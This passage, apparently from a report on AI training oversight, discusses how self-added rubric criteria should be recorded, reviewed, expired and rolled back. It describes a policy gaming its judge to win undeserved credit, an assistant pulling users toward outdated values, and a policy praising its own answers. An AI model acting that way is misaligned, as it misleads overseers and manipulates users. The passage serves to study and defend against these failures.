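A useful record would show who or what proposed the term, which answers prompted it, the exact version used at each training step, the test results, and any dissent. If the policy later starts comforting everyone, developers could find out when the criterion about fear took effect and what the reviewers knew.

Approvals should also expire, because people's values change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that keeps an estimate M of its user's values V and updates it at each step:

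new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

Suppose the user's values (V) move from 0 to 1. If they stayed there, an assistant with λ = 0.1 would have an estimate (M) of 0.1 after one step and 0.65 after ten. But the assistant also pulls the user's values towards its estimate by α × (M − V). With α = 0.2, the first pull is −0.2, so the values don't stay at 1. In the paper's simulations, an assistant that adapts slowly but influences people strongly can lock them into outdated values.

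In this model, people use the assistant more when its estimate matches their values, even if both have become a poor fit for the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The result comes from equations rather than measurements of real users, but it suggests that when an approval expires, reviewers should also consult people who have not been using the system, because its regular users may have come to share its priorities.

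Rollback is harder for an objective than for code. Ouroboros can restore an earlier reviewed version without another review, which makes sense in an emergency. Deleting a criterion from a rubric stops it from affecting future training, but the policy keeps what it has already learned, so developers also need saved copies of the policy. If they discover at step 450 that a criterion added at step 200 was bad, returning to the copy from step 200 discards 250 steps of training, including any useful progress.

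Early warning reduces that loss. Yan and colleagues compared a Diplomacy run that kept improving with one that stalled. The runs' rewards diverged at step 9, but a feature linked to correctly ending a phase of the game had already diverged at step 6. The researchers found this signal afterwards and did not use it to intervene. Developers could track how often answers meet an approved criterion and repeat the tests if that rate changes suddenly.

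Some re-review is necessary even without a warning, because a judge that grades ordinary answers correctly may misgrade answers from a policy trained to satisfy it. Reviewers should therefore repeat the check of the description on the trained policy's own answers. For the criterion about fear, people would mark 200 new answers and compare their verdicts with the judge's. If the share of undeserved credit has risen from 5% to 30%, then even though the criterion's wording is unchanged, the original approval no longer applies.

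### The cost of waiting

Self-made terms are attractive partly because a system can add them as soon as a new fault appears, and review delays them. If a policy starts to praise its own answers and the rule against self-praise waits two weeks for review, the habit may be well established before the rule takes effect. The reviewers may also be looking at answers that the policy no longer writes.

This is a good argument against reviewing every criterion in full, but a weaker one against having any review. A change control plan lets routine criteria take effect at once. A rule against a new fault could also take effect immediately, with a small weight, and expire after 50 steps unless a person renews it. The weight should be small because an urgent rule can be wrong too. For example, a hasty rule against "unnecessary warnings" could teach the policy to drop necessary ones.

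Better criteria can provide much of their benefit without being added within the same step. The tests in *Rubrics on Trial* and the repairs in RubricArmor improved policies even though both were done before training, while the criteria that *DR Tulu* added during training contributed only a small part of the improvement. If a new term could reverse a serious verdict, a developer can pause the run or continue with the old rubric, and either usually loses less work than discarding hundreds of steps later.

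Waiting for a review does further harm when the existing rubric is already causing harm. If the current chest-pain rubric rewards a dangerous dose, every training step without a correction reinforces that dose. The developer should stop training on those prompts until somebody has reviewed the new criterion, which protects patients without letting the model correct its own objective unsupervised.
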